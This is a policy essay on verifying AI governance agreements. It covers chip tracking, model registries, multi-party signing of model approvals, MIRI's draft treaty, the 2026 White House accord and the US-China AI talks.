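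*Compute at Scale* estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide have a capacity of at least 0.1 megawatts, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors could not easily check them all. Scher and Thiergart think looking for buildings may work if governments only care about sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. For smaller sites, they recommend tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards.

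The simplest system needs no new technology. Owners report where each chip is, a registry records every sale and move, and inspectors visit declared sites to check a random sample. If an owner has secretly removed 250 of 5,000 chips, an inspector who looks for 60 chips chosen at random from the 5,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

Tracking works best for chips that nobody has sold yet. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Chinese owners have about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million chips, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips probably aren't hidden, but the 5,000 in the example would be only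 about 0.1 per cent of them.

Governments therefore need to track chips and search for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments can keep new chips out of hidden sites, they only have to find the existing sites once, when an agreement begins. That first search is the part most likely to fail as violations require less computing. There may be no records of smuggled chips, and Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips before an agreement or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

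### The "Closing Window" argument

*The Closing Window*, published in June 2026, asks what would cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, give substantial help in building another model that could, or do either after someone modified it. The central argument goes like this:

1. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.
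2. As long as no catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments only have to monitor clusters large enough to train one.
3. Once such a model exists, they have to monitor every cluster that could run a copy.
4. Deleting the model doesn't undo this, because nobody can prove that no copy survives.

It would therefore be far easier never to train such models than to contain them. The number of possible clusters illustrates the difference. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could form at most about 2,000 clusters of 10,000, but more than 1.2 million clusters of 16. Barnett says governments could check whether chips run only approved models, but they would have to check even small clusters.

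Current rules don't prepare for this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing computing thresholds typically assume nothing about inference.

Watching large training runs indefinitely would also not be enough, because training keeps becoming more efficient. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from threefold, the figure mentioned earlier, to sixtyfold. If a dangerous model took 10,000 chips to train today, 16 chips could train it in the same time after about six years at the slower rate, or about 19 months at the faster one. Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, though this restriction may be harder to verify than a limit on chips.

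The argument is convincing if a few chips are enough to do catastrophic harm with some future model. Nobody knows when that will be true, and Barnett acknowledges that there may be no clear warning before a point of no return. He takes this as a reason to act early, but a government that doubts the danger could see it as a reason not to make large sacrifices now.

### Can a registry ignore the models outside it?

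One reply is that governments don't need to track every model, only those above a certain level of capability. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to be much easier if only the most capable systems matter. But whether open models fall below that level depends heavily on whether it is relative or fixed. If it covers only the best few models at any time, open models will usually fall below it. If it is a fixed ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, open models would reach it about four months after closed ones at the current lag, unless governments had restricted their release by then.

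Another reply is that large-scale use of a model still takes many chips. Someone who wants thousands of copies to work on AI research, or to run a huge disinformation campaign, needs far more than one small cluster. Barnett accepts a version of this reply for models that become dangerous only when they can think for a very long time, since that may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. However, copies answering separate questions don't have to exchange data, so inference is much easier than training to spread across many locations. The operator would still have to acquire the chips, so chip tracking is important here too, but it would not help against harms that need only one copy.

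The most practical response is for governments to set a cut-off date, accept that they can't trace models already in circulation, and require records for every powerful model trained afterwards. Barnett's plan would similarly let people keep using today's models, on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. The rules would also have to cover the publication of new weights, or governments would keep losing track of models they had just registered. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting open releases, though many developers and users would object.

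People could still fine-tune and distill models that predate the cut-off, and better techniques might make those models more dangerous than they were at the time. The cut-off therefore has to come early enough to leave a margin between what untracked models can do and what would be catastrophic. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a government that waited for the first clearly dangerous model would have little time left to set the cut-off date.

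## Who approves models, holds the keys and sees the records

Once a government has set a cut-off date, an authority needs the power to approve later models, allow changes to them, withdraw permission and open the logs, even if the records are perfect. Whoever holds all four powers largely controls who can use advanced AI, so it matters a great deal how institutions divide them.

### One approval under three institutions

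Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune M, a registered model with 70 billion weights, on 30 billion tokens of customer-service conversations, and then run the resulting model, N, in data centre B. The fine-tuning takes 6 operations per weight per token, or about 1.3 × 10²² operations in total.

Under national licensing, the developer would apply to an agency in its own country, much as a drug company does for a new medicine. The agency would check the training record, have N tested and sign a registry entry that limits N to customer service in data centre B. It could later demand the logs or revoke the licence, and the developer could appeal to a court. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, because the courts and police that would enforce it already exist. But a foreign government would have to trust the agency's account of what N is, and the agency's own government could tell it to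 ignore a military model.

A treaty organisation would involve the foreign government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty in full. The treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

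N's training run is above the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² operations, so the developer's government would have to report it in advance, with all the code, all the data and an estimate of the operations. Inspectors from both countries would go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The technical body could ask for checkpoints and the finished model, and could pause the run if N showed worrying abilities. This procedure covers how the developer makes N, but not whether N may be used in customer service.

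Joint signatures would put a similar rule into the chips. Suppose a US agency, a Chinese agency and the technical body each hold a private key. Each examines the evidence in a trusted cluster and, if satisfied, signs a statement containing N's hash, the permitted site and an expiry date. The chips in data centre B load N only if they find at least two valid signatures. If the chips can withstand tampering by their owner, a government that lost the vote couldn't simply ignore the result. The arrangement would still need a law or treaty to determine who gets a key.

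| Power | National licensing body | MIRI's draft treaty | Two of three signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit a new model | The agency | Inspectors from both countries, for runs above 10²² operations | Any two key holders |
| Authorise an alteration | The agency | The same inspectors, for runs from 10²² to 10²³ operations | Any two key holders |
| Revoke permission | The agency, subject to appeal | The technical body can pause training or have chips switched off | The key holders let the approval expire |
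| Inspect records | The agency, under national law | The technical body's staff, under supervision | Any two key holders, if the log is encrypted for them |

### How many keys to require

Requiring more signatures makes a wrongful approval less likely and a deadlock more likely. Suppose each party has a 5 per cent chance of losing its key to a thief, and a 5 per cent chance of withholding its signature for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a trade dispute. If these events are independent, the odds are:

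| Signatures needed | Thief can approve a model | Good model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01 per cent | 14 per cent |

Requiring two of three signatures looks best here, but rival states may each insist on a veto. MIRI's draft gives both countries a veto, so its written approvals work like a rule that requires two signatures out of two.

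The parties can split the key to an encrypted log in a similar way. If the key is the number 7, they can use a line that starts at 7, such as 7 + 4*x*. Its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19, and each of the three parties gets one of them. Any two parties can work out the line, and therefore the key, from their values, but one value alone doesn't reveal the key because a line from any starting point could pass through it. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic with remainders.

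Nobody can take back a signature, so to make approvals revocable, either they must expire quickly or the chips must check a current list of withdrawn ones. In an emergency, waiting for a second signature might take too long. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body tighten the training thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A key system could similarly let one party suspend a model for 30 days, though a hostile government might use this to disrupt a competitor.

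### What MIRI's draft would allow and monitor

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs advance approval and listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
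| Post-training with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited, with the same possible exceptions |
| Changing a model's prompt | Doesn't count as training |

The upper limit for new models is about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models were above the upper limit in mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so the draft only limits how much anyone may change them and does not try to stop people from using them.

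These thresholds are far too high for tracing. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples, which could be enough to remove its safeguards, takes about 24,000 times less computation than the monitoring threshold, so nobody would have to report it. This fits the draft's purpose, since removing a model's safeguards doesn't make it superintelligent, but an investigator trying to identify which model wrote a piece of propaganda would get little help.

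The draft would track chips much more closely. Within 120 days, each government would have to submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, with its location and the chips' serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Even broken chips would stay on record until they were destroyed under supervision.

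The technical body could monitor the declared sites with inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, reruns of declared work and mechanisms inside the chips. If it couldn't verify that the chips were free of prohibited work, the owner would have to switch them off. The main task is to distinguish training from inference on existing models, since inference is generally allowed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling inference as well would take more invasive measures.

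### Narrower checks and the White House accord

A narrower rule, such as a promise to serve customers the model that evaluators tested, doesn't require a search for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues object to monitoring only the chips that owners volunteer, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. That objection is a good one for a ban on dangerous training, but it matters much less for a promise to customers.

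The US government has so far chosen voluntary audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each will also work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement.

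*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a new law and doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

None of the four commitments requires a company to record its models' identities, changes or copies. An auditor could find that all the controls work as intended without checking that the tested model is the one customers now use. But the companies agreed to meet to set standards, and they could add such a check there. The accord also states that turning the commitments into law later may make sense.

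Two other federal measures could lead to further federal action. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a June 2026 order for a voluntary scheme in which the government examines frontier models before public release. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

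### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their plan, such as centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because control over a superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people. They also suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon but has little force for others. It also does little to reassure other countries, because two governments would hold the vetoes unless they chose to expand the council, and countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy AI chips.

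Users have reason to worry about surveillance, because rerunning a model or filtering its answers means processing people's conversations. A trusted cluster that outputs only a pass or a fail would keep inspectors from reading those conversations. But a government could still change what counts as a fail, and could use a filter for weapons requests to find political dissent too. Requiring another party's signature for every new filter would help, unless both parties wanted the same censorship.

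Monitoring might also spread to home computers as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer machines and consider it morally undesirable, so they propose restricting the research that makes training more efficient. The draft thus protects ordinary users' privacy partly by limiting researchers' freedom. Rejecting both kinds of control means accepting that the limits on training will weaken each year.

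The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. In the example, a Chinese inspector could read an American developer's training code, or the other way round. The draft limits this risk by keeping the review on site or on approved secure systems, logging access to the data and forbidding inspectors to remove data or storage devices. But an inspector could memorize a valuable training method, which may be only a few lines long. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the US lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They would use more automated checks at the most sensitive sites. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace some of the inspectors' reading, but they aren't ready for training runs of this size.

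Small developers would escape most of the rules. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the prohibited level, and very few individuals own that many. But a university laboratory with three servers of eight H100s each would be covered. It might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues compare to ordinary cloud computing. The comparison is fair for the hardware, but the limits on research would be a much heavier burden. Above 10²² operations, the laboratory couldn't try a new method until the technical body had added it to the approved list.

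In the United States, a licensing law would also have to withstand court challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a separate MIRI report from September 2025, covers this issue, focusing on the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. If a court treated model weights as speech, requiring permission to publish them could be an unconstitutional prior restraint. A licence to operate a very large cluster is probably easier to defend, since it regulates what people do with machines. An agency would also need clear authority from Congress, because in 2024 US courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

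Governments have forced private companies to comply with treaties before. Scher and colleagues cite the US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. They suggest that if the government had to seize chips, it could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

The hashes in the earlier ledger could not show that an engineer had carried a copy of M out on a portable drive, but a colleague who saw the drive could report it. People can also know about copies made before monitoring began, or about an order to keep a second set of records.

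Interviews are particularly useful for finding hidden sites and prohibited research. Scher and colleagues suggest questioning technicians who know how to build data centres, since a secret one would need their skills. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict. Governments could check a group that small through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes. These methods could find research that compute accounting would miss because it uses no chips, such as ideas worked out on a whiteboard.

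The draft also provides protected reporting channels and incentives for whistleblowers. As with scattered training, these measures help less when few people know the secret. If each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, a project with 200 staff has a 98 per cent chance of exposure, but one with five staff has a 10 per cent chance. The true odds are probably worse for the verifier, because the organisers would choose loyal staff and a state can threaten their families.

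Reports from people can also be false or malicious, so inspectors and devices are more useful together. A report can direct inspectors to a building, where they can count the chips and hash the files.

Arms control offers precedents for inspection, but they are harder to apply to models because models can be copied. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile plants, weigh large vehicles and in some cases X-ray them. Inspectors at a data centre could use the same methods to stop someone from removing racks of chips, but they would struggle to catch someone carrying out a copy of a large model's weights on a drive that fits in a coat pocket.

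### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly the same except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections, model records or limits on training. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

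The next exchange was due in November. That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing test methods could make a later agreement easier, but it wouldn't show either side which models the other was running.

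An incident channel also depends on each government finding out what has happened and reporting it honestly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

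After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a rule about use, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

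Model records would be little help with this rule. They could show which model recommended a strike, but not whether an officer weighed the recommendation or approved it without reading it. To find that out, inspectors would need access to military command posts, which states guard even more closely than their data centres. A treaty organisation of the kind MIRI proposes also looks unlikely under the current US administration, since Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
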